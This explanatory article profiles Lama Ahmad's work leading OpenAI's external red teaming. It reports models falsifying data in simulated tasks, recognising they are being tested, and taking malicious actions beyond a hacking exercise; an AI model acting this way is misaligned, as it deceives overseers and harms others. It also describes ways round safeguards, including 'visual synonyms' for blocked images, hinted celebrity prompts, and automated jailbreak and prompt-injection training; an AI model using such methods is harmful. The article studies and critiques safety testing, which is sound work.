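# Lama Ahmad on why AI companies need outside experts to assess their models

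## Lama Ahmad's role at OpenAI and the record of her public statements

Lama Ahmad works at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, where she has led its work with outside testers, such as chemists, lawyers and linguists, who look for dangers in its AI models. This is usually called external red teaming. Red teaming means probing an AI system in a structured way, with people or other AI systems, to find harmful outputs, capabilities or weaknesses. It is external when the testers come from outside the company that built the model. Since 2024 Ahmad has argued in talks, interviews and panels that a company cannot find its models' risks alone.

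Ahmad has a stake in how outside testing is judged, because she has run the programme she argues for and OpenAI sells the models being tested. She also knows the work at first hand, so her account of how the testing is done deserves more trust than her account of how well it works.

### Career and duties

Ahmad trained mainly in social science. She has a degree in social research and public policy from NYU Abu Dhabi, with a minor in interactive media and technology, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's biography *Lama Ahmad*. She spent a year at the UN Pulse Lab Jakarta as a Luce Scholar (an American fellowship for work in Asia), studying the ethics of data-driven technologies in the region. She also worked on Facebook's Open Research & Transparency team, where, according to The Asia Foundation, elections and democracy were a particular concern. In NYU Abu Dhabi's interview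 *The Real Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, she traced her interest in biased AI models to a second-year course called the Politics of Code.

Ahmad was at first a policy researcher at OpenAI. The notice for her March 2024 talk, OpenAI's *Red Teaming AI Systems*, places her on the Policy Research team and lists four duties: red teaming, the Researcher Access Program, "third party assessment and auditing", and public input projects. The Researcher Access Program gives outside researchers credits to use OpenAI's products in studies of how to deploy AI responsibly. The public input projects seek people's views on how AI systems should behave.

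Later in 2024 her title changed. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), a report on a workshop held that October, lists her as "Technical Program Manager and Red Teaming Lead". Data & Society, a research institute that hosted her on a panel, calls her technical program manager of trustworthy AI and places her in OpenAI's safety systems team. The four duties are the same as before, so she seems to have moved from the policy side of the company to the safety side without changing her work, though nothing public explains why.

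Her position at the end of 2026 is less certain. Her X profile still named OpenAI in August 2026, which suggests she worked there but does not show whether she still ran external testing.

### What red teaming is, and two things it is not

The term "red teaming" comes from military and security practice, where an organisation authorises a group, the red team, to play the enemy and attack its plans or systems. Data & Society also counts the fight against disinformation among the method's sources. AI companies use the term for more than attacks. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines it as a structured search for the risks of a new system, carried out by people or by AI. A tester may play a criminal trying to get round the model's refusals, or an ordinary user who asks an ordinary question and gets a false answer.

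It is easy to confuse with automated evaluation and third-party assessment. An automated evaluation is a fixed test that software runs and scores, so the company can track the results over time. In a third-party assessment, an independent organisation judges a model or a company's safety claims.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot gives dangerous advice about combining medicines. For external red teaming, it asks a pharmacist to spend some hours with the model, as a domain expert chosen for knowing medicines rather than AI. The model gives a sound answer to a plain question about a painkiller. The pharmacist then poses as a patient who mentions a blood thinner only in passing, under a foreign brand name, and the model misses it. Nobody had written that case down beforehand, but the pharmacist thought of it because patients talk that way.

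For an automated evaluation, the company writes 400 questions about medicines with known right answers, some of them based on the pharmacist's finding, and software puts them to each new version of the model. One version scores 88% and the next 95%. The test costs little to repeat, but it can find only the kinds of mistakes that somebody has already thought to cover in the questions.

A third-party assessment begins with a claim, such as a company's statement that its model handles questions about medicines safely. An independent patient-safety organisation then checks whether the evidence supports that claim. Its staff might run their own tests, or read the 400 test questions and notice that none is about a child. They might well conclude that the 95% figure is accurate but the claim is too broad.

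OpenAI now uses much the same vocabulary. The glossary of its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an evaluation as a "particular test or measurement within an assessment", and an assessment as a broader judgement that may also draw on documents and interviews.

After a red-teaming campaign, OpenAI's staff sort the examples by whether they break an existing policy or show the need for a new one. They also check the quality of the data and turn what is usable into automated evaluations for later models. What testers can find depends on which version of the model they receive. Testing an early version without safeguards helps show what the model can do, but it reveals little about gaps in the safeguards the company plans to add. OpenAI therefore sometimes gives testers several versions during one campaign.

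OpenAI has changed how it distinguishes red teaming from assessment. At the October 2024 workshop, as Stanford HAI reported, Ahmad divided the company's outside work into external red teaming, which looks for new risks or stress-tests a system and yields new evaluations; third-party assessments by specialists, including government AI safety institutes; and independent research, such as OpenAI's collaboration with Stanford on a broad public benchmark for language models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reserves red teaming for stress-testing safeguards and supplying data for evaluations. When biology experts tried their own scenarios on a model trained not to refuse, and scored how much it would help a novice, OpenAI counted that as a form of third-party assessment. The same exercise would also fit its 2024 definition of external red teaming. Some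 of the change from year to year in how much "red teaming" or "assessment" the company did is therefore likely to come from relabelling.

The word "independent" also needs qualification. Third-party assessors have more freedom than red teamers to choose their methods, but they sign non-disclosure agreements with OpenAI, and the company reviews and approves what they publish, checking for confidentiality and factual accuracy. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result.

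### From DALL-E 2 to the Red Teaming Network

OpenAI traces its outside testing to early 2022 and DALL-E 2, a system that makes images from written descriptions. In a late-2024 interview with MIT Technology Review, Ahmad explained that it was the first product OpenAI had made so accessible. When only a few engineers use a research model, its failures can stay private, but members of the public will use an image generator in many ways its makers would not think to try.

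The group consisted of 23 outside researchers whom OpenAI invited in February 2022, according to a Vox article from that year archived in the AI Incident Database. The article also gives an example of a fault that was hard to fix. Researchers tried to remove sexual content from DALL-E 2's training images because it could disproportionately harm women, but the system then produced fewer images of women overall. Outside testers can report either problem, but choosing between them is a product decision that the company makes.

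DALL-E 2 also led to Ahmad's earliest known public appearance, in a KQED radio discussion called *The Cat Is Out of the Bag*. She, the digital-forensics researcher Hany Farid and others discussed whether image generators were safe and how they might affect disinformation, bias and violent content online.

OpenAI went further for GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023. According to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023), it hired about 50 academics and experts to probe the model over six months. One of them, Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering at the University of Rochester, got GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. His test shows what a domain expert adds, since a tester who didn't know chemistry could have received the same answer without being able to tell whether it was dangerous or nonsense. In its 2024 post, OpenAI listed as one limit of red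 teaming that people need more knowledge to judge the risk of models' outputs as the models improve.

Another member of the group, Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, tested whether GPT-4 could help with crime. In CSET's summary, *OpenAI's red team*, she warned that "things behave differently once they're actually in use in the real environment", which limits what any testing before release can show. She also called for a public ledger of incidents involving language models. Fifty experts testing for six months was a serious effort by the standards of 2022, but their work was still a tiny sample of what millions of users will do.

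OpenAI had previously assembled testers separately for each major release. In 2023 it set up a standing pool, the Red Teaming Network, through an open call with applications closing on 1 December (OpenAI, 2023). The call named 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, child safety, linguistics and steganography (hiding messages). Applicants did not need experience with AI. OpenAI wanted people from many countries, preferably people who spoke more than one language, and told them that as little as five hours a year would be useful.

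OpenAI chooses the network's members, decides whom to call on for each project, and pays them for their time. Members work under non-disclosure agreements but remain free to publish other research. Their findings may stay confidential indefinitely, although the company pointed out that it had often published red-teaming results in its system cards, the reports on testing, risks and safeguards that it issues with its models. The arrangement can give the company knowledge it lacks, but the public cannot learn from it alone whether the company acted on what it heard. In the call, OpenAI described the network as a complement to "externally specified governance practices, such as third party audits".

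The pool of external testers had grown by the time of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. OpenAI reported to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it had worked with more than 100 external red teamers, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. They had access to successive versions of the model for several months before release. These figures measure the breadth of the pool, but not how many problems the testers found or how many of those OpenAI fixed.

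### Where Ahmad has spoken, and what remains of it

Ahmad spoke about outside testing at NeurIPS, the large machine-learning conference, in a talk to an affinity group for Muslim researchers. In the talk, *Human and AI Evaluations for Safety and Robustness Testing* (Ahmad, 2024), she described how human judgement and AI tools complement each other. The table lists it with her other known appearances on the subject.

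| Date | Host | Subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, when DALL-E 2 was new | KQED Forum, radio | Promise and dangers of AI images | Article about the broadcast |
| March 2024 | NYU Abu Dhabi, interview | Her work and AI's effects on society | Her answers in print |
| 7 March 2024 (GMT) | OpenAI Forum, online talk | Red teaming of AI systems | Video behind a sign-in; written summaries |
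| 28 October 2024 | Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Humane Intelligence, online workshop | Third-party evaluation of AI | Video; written account by Stanford HAI |
| Late 2024 | MIT Technology Review, interview | How OpenAI tests its models | Short quotations |
| December 2024 | Muslims in ML, at NeurIPS | Human and automated testing | Title and abstract by Ahmad |
| 2025 | Data & Society, panel | Red teaming in the public interest | Description of the event and its speakers |

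Ahmad has held her post for years, but the record of her public statements is thin, and very little of it is in her own words. The Forum talk is the fullest statement of her case. OpenAI scheduled half an hour for it and another half-hour for questions, but viewing the recording requires signing in. Without signing in, people can read only an unsigned summary, OpenAI's *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024), which paraphrases the talk except for one phrase in quotation marks, "full stack policy challenge".

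The paraphrase is not always reliable. A second, longer write-up titled *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024), which OpenAI dated October 2024, has Ahmad citing "early efforts like the release of DALL-E 3 and later systems like ChatGPT". That order is wrong, because ChatGPT came out in 2022, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, from October 2023, describes safeguards that ChatGPT already had when OpenAI combined the two products. OpenAI's own history and Ahmad's remark to MIT Technology Review both confirm that outside experts had tested DALL-E 2 well over a year earlier. Ahmad may have misspoken, but it seems more likely that whoever wrote the summary made the mistake. The error is harmless in itself, but it is a good reason not to base an argument on the exact wording of these summaries.

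The other sources are firmer but short. Only one of the five answers in the NYU Abu Dhabi interview touches on red teaming. Ahmad describes it as a way of bringing in various groups before a release "to help us assess the risks", wording that suggests outsiders help while OpenAI does the assessing. In her opening remarks at the October 2024 workshop, which took about nine minutes, she said the field has no clear framework for deciding which outside evaluators are trustworthy, and on what subjects. Her own programme does not solve this problem, and until the field has such a framework, each company decides for itself whom to trust with testing its models. The NeurIPS abstract gives a subject but no findings.

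The most careful statement of the reasoning behind Ahmad's work is a paper she co-wrote, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). It gives several purposes for bringing in outsiders. Most are technical: discovering new risks, stress-testing mitigations (changes to a model, product or policy that reduce a known risk), and improving the measures that companies use. But the last is "enhancing public trust and the legitimacy of AI risk assessments". A red-teaming campaign could achieve the technical purposes and fail at that one if the public never learns what the testers found. All four authors wrote as OpenAI staff, so the paper is evidence of a position she shares with her employer. OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 posts on third-party testing carry only the company's name, and her part in them, if any, is unknown.

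## The 2024 OpenAI Forum talk: what outside experts find that a company misses

Ahmad began her March 2024 talk by arguing that AI was now so widely used that its failures could affect many more kinds of people. In the written version that OpenAI posted that October, she says testers must look at normal use as well as attacks. She concluded that a company needs experts from many fields to understand how its models might fail. In the question period, the audience raised culture and region, asking how far local context should shape a model's behaviour.

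Her phrase "full stack policy challenge" borrows a programming term for work that covers every layer of a product. She meant that red teaming starts when a company first conceives a model and involves several teams from then on. Outside experts cannot test a model that does not exist yet, but they can help list what might go wrong in their own field. OpenAI's notice for the talk, *Virtual Event*, includes this among their tasks.

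The audience also raised the concern that a model that avoids every sensitive topic is of little use in medicine and the life sciences. Ahmad replied that red teaming measures risk and does not by itself determine how cautious a model should be. Expert testers could help here too, since a doctor can recognise a refusal that gets in the way of ordinary medical work.

### How OpenAI plans a round of testing

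Eight months after the talk, Ahmad and colleagues published their procedure for having outside experts assess models. They want these experts to find new risks, test safeguards, contribute knowledge of a field or region, and make the results more trustworthy by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest.

OpenAI's staff first work out what harm the model might do, to whom, and who or what would cause it, and then choose testers to match. For GPT-4 they gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3 they were more concerned with misleading images and bias. Outside testers can later add or remove areas, but the staff's first choice determines whom OpenAI invites, so a danger that nobody on the staff has imagined will come up only if an invited tester thinks of it.

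OpenAI then decides which version of the model the testers will use. Every option has a drawback.

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model can do at an early stage | Harder to use, so it may seem less capable than the final model |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses when it should | Differs from what the public will get |
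| Before release, with safeguards on the model and the product | Whether the filters around the model work | May lack the monitoring and enforcement of the released product |
| After release | How the whole product holds up | Users already have it |

OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions when it is looking for unknown risks, but it may fix the topic, the imagined attacker and the form of the answer when it wants to check a known one. In the DALL-E 3 campaign, it gave testers access both through ChatGPT and directly through code, and the same request could produce different results because the safeguards differed. Testers usually record the exact prompt and output, the type of harm, how serious they think it is and why.

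OpenAI turns some of these records into repeatable tests. For example, GPT-4's testers discovered that the model could convert text to and from codes such as Base64. OpenAI's staff then built evaluations of whether one model could encode a message for another to decode. For DALL-E 3, according to Ahmad and colleagues, staff had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' own. A classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, then checked whether the system refused or safely reworded each request.

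According to the OpenAI report published with DALL-E 3 a year earlier, however, some of the test prompts came from early users and GPT-4 wrote the rest. Both accounts could be true if GPT-4 worked from the testers' prompts, but it is unclear how much the outsiders contributed. The role of outside testers is better documented for the image generator that OpenAI built into GPT-4o. OpenAI (2025) used testers from its Red Teaming Network and from Scale AI, a data company, and turned thousands of their conversations into automated evaluations. These measured how often the system produced forbidden images and how often it refused harmless requests.

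### Visual synonyms

One of Ahmad's examples in the talk shows how a finding can change a product. A text filter checks the words of a request, but the harm is in the picture. According to *DALL·E 2*, a newsletter article from the time, DALL-E 2 would not draw a man with blood all over his shirt but would draw a man with ketchup all over his shirt. The two pictures might look much the same. OpenAI calls harmless substitutes like ketchup "visual synonyms".

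Red teamers used the same trick to get sexual images from DALL-E, Ahmad and colleagues report, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before release. But in 2023, people testing early versions of DALL-E 3 again got round the filters with visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" for blood. A longer list of banned words cannot solve this, because there are too many ways to describe a red stain to list them all, and banning "ketchup" would block many innocent requests.

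OpenAI therefore added safeguards at several points. It filtered the most explicit images out of the training data, had ChatGPT refuse or reword risky requests, and used both blocklists and classifiers on the text. It also built a classifier that checks the finished image for sexual content. This classifier is the best defence against visual synonyms because it does not depend on the wording of the request.

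The image classifier took several attempts. At first OpenAI labelled its training images by whether the prompt looked unsafe, but an unsafe-looking prompt could produce a harmless picture. Staff corrected many labels with the help of a Microsoft image-checking tool. They then pasted sexual imagery onto harmless pictures, covering a fifth of each one, to teach the classifier to notice small offensive details. On 64 difficult images, the share it caught rose from 1.6% to 78.1%. On a separate test set, the false alarm rate fell from 22.3% to 10.4%. OpenAI kept the other safeguards because the improved classifier still missed more than a fifth of the difficult images.

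Testers also got pictures of celebrities by hinting at who they were without naming them. OpenAI had to decide which pictures of real people to allow and how to detect them. It added refusals, a longer blocklist, rewording of prompts and another image check. It then ran 500 prompts written by GPT-4 that asked for public figures. The early version had produced public figures in 2.5% of the images, and the released version produced none. With 500 difficult prompts taken from early users, the released version still produced them in about 0.7% of cases.

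### The copied voice and the image editor

GPT-4o can hold a spoken conversation, and during red teaming it sometimes began to answer in an imitation of the user's own voice. A model that can copy voices could help with fraud or impersonation. The imitation was also a fault, since the product should use only its preset voice. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI used the testers' data to build safeguards and evaluations that detect when the model departs from that voice. The testers' range of accents also helped OpenAI check whether the model worked well for different speakers.

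Ahmad's other example was inpainting, a DALL-E feature that lets a user select part of a picture and describe what should replace it. An ordinary photograph and an innocent-sounding request can together produce a harmful image, so a company cannot rely on checking each separately. Neither the summaries of the talk nor the white paper names a specific flaw that outsiders found in the feature, so the example shows only that new features need testing. The risk remains, and OpenAI's 2026 *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists a combined check of the image and the prompt among the product's safeguards.

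### Did the findings need outsiders?

Outsiders may not have been needed to find either the visual synonyms or the copied voice. Finding a visual synonym takes imagination more than expertise, and OpenAI's own staff could have noticed the voice if enough of them had talked to the model for long enough. OpenAI's accounts include no comparison of what insiders and outsiders found in the same number of hours.

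Early users, who weren't chosen for their expertise, also exposed weaknesses. By May 2022 they had made more than 3 million images with DALL-E 2, and OpenAI had used what it learned from them to improve its text filters, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). In the DALL-E 3 trial, the model sometimes produced images of public figures whom early users hadn't named in their requests, a problem red teamers also found.

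One set of figures even suggests that the users gave DALL-E 3's safeguards a harder test than the red teamers did. OpenAI scored its image classifier on how reliably it ranked sexual images above harmless ones, where 50% is no better than guessing. The first version scored 98.4% on a test set labelled "redteam2" but only 63.7% on one labelled "alpha", OpenAI's name for the user trial. OpenAI does not explain how it chose the images for each set, so the gap may partly reflect that selection.

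The case for expert testers is stronger when finding a fault requires specialist knowledge. Roya Pakzad, a researcher on technology and human rights, tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi. She told the Financial Times that the model invented a higher proportion of names, numbers and events in Farsi, which someone who couldn't read the language could not have found. Experts can also provide reassurance. DALL-E 3's testers asked for technical drawings related to chemical weapons and found the results scientifically inaccurate, a judgment that requires relevant training.

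But a company can employ its own experts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes how a bioweapons expert examined images that might help a novice make dangerous substances and judged a few accurate enough to be useful. OpenAI then applied stricter safeguards to the whole product. The system card does not say whether the expert came from outside the company, but the finding would be just as valuable either way.

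The practical case for outsiders is therefore mostly that they cover more languages and professions. OpenAI cannot keep an employee for each one, but it can pay many people for a few hours of work. The white paper's claim that outsiders bring independence needs different evidence. OpenAI chose the testers and decided what to do with their findings in all these examples, so none shows that the testers could have pressed a point the company did not want to hear.

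### What 10 to 40 hours can buy

The Financial Times interviewed more than a dozen of GPT-4's testers and reported in April 2023 that the testers each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months. Most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. If all 50 or so testers worked on those terms, OpenAI bought 500 to 2,000 hours of testing for $50,000 to $200,000. Even 2,000 hours is only about a year's work for one full-time employee, which is very little for a model meant for the whole world.

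Those hours were also unevenly spread. The people the newspaper interviewed lived mostly in the US and Europe, and Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester. Gollo noticed that the model could give prejudiced answers about particular groups. A single tester who reports such a problem cannot find out how it varies across Africa's languages and countries.

A short test can still be enough for some purposes. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University tried hard to get GPT-4 to recommend conversion therapy, even posing as a religious person from the American South, but it kept pushing back. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations was surprised at how detailed its help with a cyberattack on military systems could be. She and other security testers saw the answers become considerably safer over the months, but Pakzad still found overt stereotypes about marginalised groups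 in later versions. Testing over months let them see whether OpenAI had fixed some of the problems they found, which they could not have done in a single session.

Access mattered as much as time. Andrew White, a chemist, used plug-ins to get GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent. The plug-ins connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and with them it also found a place to make the compound. An equally skilled chemist with only the chat window would have seen less of the danger. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor of AI, had tested GPT-4 without internet access and also worried about what would happen once it had some.

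### Outside testing in 2026

By 2026 specialist organisations were doing much of the outside testing. For GPT-6 Astra, released that September, they included the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body; Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit; and the security firms Gray Swan and Irregular. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives their results alongside the company's own. SecureBio could test a version that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests, which let it measure the model's knowledge of biology more directly.

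Apollo had three days to test Astra and could see the model's written reasoning on only two of them. In one simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest reasoning setting, about half of Astra's samples showed awareness of being tested. Because of this awareness and the limited time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way. AISI also said that limited time had reduced the depth of its work on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning.

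The Astra tests are also better evidence of what outsiders add than the older examples. OpenAI gave the model very hard hacking exercises and planted tempting targets outside the permitted area, and Astra attacked none of them. AISI designed its own simulation, in which a hacking exercise seemed to have internet access by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get harmful code into other people's software. When the rules were more explicit, it did so in 2 of 500. The comparison is rough, because the two tests differ in many ways and Astra often suspected that AISI's scenario was not real. Still, AISI found a serious kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI had not found in its own test.

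OpenAI still reuses what testers find. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes checking Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing and against difficult requests from human red teamers. OpenAI also relies heavily on automation. For GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for jailbreaks, alongside the work of human experts and external testers.

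OpenAI's outside testing began with images, but the latest published evidence for images is entirely automated. The report on ChatGPT Images 2.5 names no outside testers, though some may have taken part. OpenAI ran a fixed set of prompts designed to produce forbidden images, and the main model showed the user an unsafe image in 1.09% of cases, compared with 1.64% for its predecessor, a difference that was not statistically significant. A fixed set of prompts is useful for comparing two versions, but it cannot show how the system will handle a visual synonym that nobody has thought of yet.

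## The late-2024 interview and NeurIPS talk: human testers, automated tests and the limits of both

On 21 November 2024 OpenAI published two papers on red teaming. One was the white paper on outside testers that Ahmad co-wrote. The other, by four of her colleagues, described how to train an AI model to carry out the attacks. In an interview with MIT Technology Review that month, Ahmad said that automation produces more cases, while people bring more diverse perspectives, and that OpenAI was "still thinking" about how the two fit together.

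Her NeurIPS talk in December took up the same subject. In the abstract, Ahmad wrote that people and AI tools can help each other find "vulnerabilities, unintended behaviors, and emergent risks". She did not say which of these need a person to find them, but the two papers are more specific.

### From one person's finding to a repeatable test

OpenAI distinguishes between an issue, an example and an attack. An issue is a kind of harm, such as hate speech. An example is a particular request that would cause the harm, and an attack is wording that gets the model to comply. OpenAI says people can find all three, while automated red teaming mainly helps by producing many examples and attacks.

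The pharmacist noticed that a chatbot had missed a blood thinner because the patient used a foreign brand name. More generally, the model overlooks dangerous combinations when a medicine has an unfamiliar name. A language model can now write several hundred variants of the case, with different medicines, countries and ways of mentioning the medicines. Software checks whether each reply follows a rule, such as warning about bleeding. The set then becomes an automated evaluation, much as the DALL-E 3 testers' prompts did.

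A mistake in the rule spreads just as easily. If the software accepts any reply that mentions bleeding, it will also accept one that wrongly tells the patient not to worry about bleeding. That is a good reason to keep the pharmacist involved after the first finding. Ahmad and colleagues say testers contribute mainly by writing prompts and judging the model's answers.

### Training one model to attack another

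*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) addresses the difficulty of getting automated red teaming to produce attacks that are both varied and effective. When engineers ask a language model to write attacks, it writes many different ones, but almost none work. Engineers can instead use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model whenever an attack succeeds and adjusting it to earn more reward. The model then tends to find one attack that works and repeat it almost word for word, so the company learns about only one weakness in the system it is testing.

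The researchers split the job in two. A language model first proposes many different goals, each with its own test of whether an attack has achieved it. It can invent the goals or extract them from old records of human red teaming, so people's earlier work can feed the automated method here too. The researchers then train a separate attacker to reach the goals. It makes several attempts at each one, and its reward is a product of four terms:

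$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{example}} \times R_{\text{diversity}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

The success term is high when the target model misbehaves. The example term applies to the first attempt and rewards staying close to a sample attack for that goal, which stops attacks on different goals from becoming alike. The diversity term applies to later attempts and equals one minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. The length term penalises long attacks, because padding could otherwise make an attack seem original. The reward multiplies these terms, so an attacker gets little for succeeding repeatedly in the same way. In the fullest version, the diversity term ignores an attack's subject and compares only its style.

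The table shows how well four methods drew unsafe replies from GPT-4 Turbo. The attacking models were about the size of the older GPT-3.5. A higher variety score means the attacks differed more from one another.

| Method | Success rate | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with no training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Training on success, with a length penalty | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
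| Training with varied goals, without the diversity reward | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Full method, with repeated attempts and a reward for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method's attacks succeeded somewhat less often but were much more varied. The method also worked for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads for a user, such as a web page. It succeeded in 35% of cases, compared with 2% for prompting alone, and its attacks were almost as varied overall.

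But the success rates in the table overstate how often the attacks achieved their goals. An attack counted as successful if moderation software flagged the reply as unsafe, even if the reply had little to do with the goal. The attackers trained on repeated attempts achieved their specific goals only 3% of the time. They had mostly learned to get something unsafe out of GPT-4 Turbo and to ignore the specific task. The prompt-injection results do not have this problem, since achieving the goal was the only measure of success.

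The researchers also read the attacks and found that those from a rival method looked much the same, even though the software's measure had rated them as varied. This gives Ahmad's view a little support, because it took human readers to notice the similarity.

Nazneen Rajani, who co-wrote a 2023 guide to red teaming that Ahmad's white paper cites, told MIT Technology Review about another problem, which is that a model may test itself too leniently. The method in the companion paper partly addresses this. Its attacker was a different model from its target and had no safety training, because an attacker with safety training might refuse the work. However, the judges were also AI models, including OpenAI's own moderation software. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can succeed by fooling the judge instead of the target, which they call an open problem. Ahmad has not publicly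 replied to Rajani.

Loss of variety is still a problem when developers reward only success. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a small open model to attack another and tracked how much its attacks for the same goal differed. After 12 updates against a target that never changed, the attacks kept only about half of their original variety. When the target also learned to defend itself, they kept 89%, but the narrowing was only delayed. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so training continually favored repetition. Tava ran each condition only once. The experiment also gave no reward for novelty, so it suggests a risk in leaving that reward out and is not evidence against the method of Beutel and colleagues.

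### What Ahmad concedes and what her critics add

In the questions after her Forum talk, Ahmad called red teaming a tool for measuring risks over time and not a definitive solution, according to OpenAI's summary. Automated tests suit measurement over time better than human ones. Ahmad and colleagues warn that a red teaming campaign tests a model at one moment, and that its findings may no longer hold once the company updates the model. Automation has since reduced this problem. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI promised to run automated red teaming for as long as the model is in use, and to retest its safeguards whenever someone reports a new way around them.

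The white paper lists several other limits:

- Human red teaming costs so much time and money that smaller organisations may be unable to do it at scale.
- Testers have to think like attackers and look at harmful material, which can hurt them psychologically. The risk is greater for people from marginalised groups.
- A newly discovered attack is dangerous information, since publishing it could help criminals.
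- Testers see a model early, which may give them an unfair advantage in their own research or business.
- As models improve, fewer people know enough to judge how dangerous an answer is.

When OpenAI announced the paper, it repeated the points about ageing, dangerous information and expertise, but left out those about cost, early access and the harm testing can do to testers.

Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent, and they reasonably hope that automation will spare people some of the worst material. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares the push to automate red teaming with the automation of content moderation (removing harmful posts from online platforms), and warns that badly designed automation could leave testers fewer chances to build their skill. If software takes over all the routine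 attacks, it is unclear where new testers would get the practice they need to become experts.

Because publishing attacks can be dangerous, a company's testing is also harder to check. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep a working attack secret, but the same secrecy would also hide merely embarrassing findings. The white paper proposes "externally specified thresholds and practices for accountability of discovered risks", meaning that someone outside the company should help decide how much risk is too much.

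Andrew Strait, then associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, raised a more basic objection in MIT Technology Review. He argued that nobody can properly test a general-purpose model, because nobody can say in advance what people will use it for. Ahmad largely conceded this, telling the magazine that OpenAI would not "cover every one" of the uses and that companies building on its models must do their own testing.

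Her answer works well for a hospital that builds a tool for summarising patients' notes, because the hospital knows who will use the tool and what a serious mistake would look like, and OpenAI doesn't. Her answer works less well for a small firm, given what her own white paper says about cost. It doesn't work for ChatGPT, because OpenAI offers it directly to the public for almost any purpose and no other company is involved to do the remaining tests.

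Time is another limit, and the white paper hardly discusses it. According to a 2024 Washington Post report, reprinted in the Sun Journal, OpenAI staff compressed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, into a single week to meet a May launch date. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, and one person familiar with the matter said, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the team responsible told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". As a fallback, the team could release an earlier version it had already tested if the results were alarming.

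Ahmad has not publicly answered this report. An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future. OpenAI says its external testers had access to versions of GPT-4o over several months, so the rushed week does not show that outside red teaming was rushed too. Even after Held's promise of more time, one outside tester, Apollo Research, had only three days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

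Strait drew a broader conclusion from the episode, telling the Post, "We have no meaningful assurances that internal policies are being faithfully followed." More testers, human or automated, would not resolve that objection, because it is about whether the company follows its own rules.

### Are people still essential?

In the Forum talk, Ahmad said automated methods were increasingly useful but people were still essential for finding new and subtle risks. Researchers have since compared human and automated testing several times, and automation has done better over time.

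*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), an early comparison of manual and automated testing, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website where people try to break AI systems in set challenges. Users eventually solved 47.6% of the challenges they tried by manual attempts alone and 69.5% of those where they used some automation. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, however, people working by hand were about five times as fast when they succeeded.

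Those figures probably overstate how much automation helped. More than half of the "automated" cases also included manual work. Few users automated anything, and those who knew how to may have been more skilled. The researchers also classed any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so some of the advantage may come from persistence.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared people with an automated search on the same 29 prompt-injection scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours the people, since there were often hundreds of them and the search had one run at each scenario. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75% and the search beat the other two, but a large and varied group still found attacks that the search missed.

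Human testers and automated tests also missed different things. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people often overlook strange-looking inputs that automated methods discover, while automated methods had not found some strategies that people invented. Such strategies often work on many models.

In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a much stronger automated attacker. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the company trained it against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it made a defender fail, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and still finishing their work. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find better attacks. OpenAI used as much computing power for this as for some of its largest post-training runs, which follow a model's initial training.

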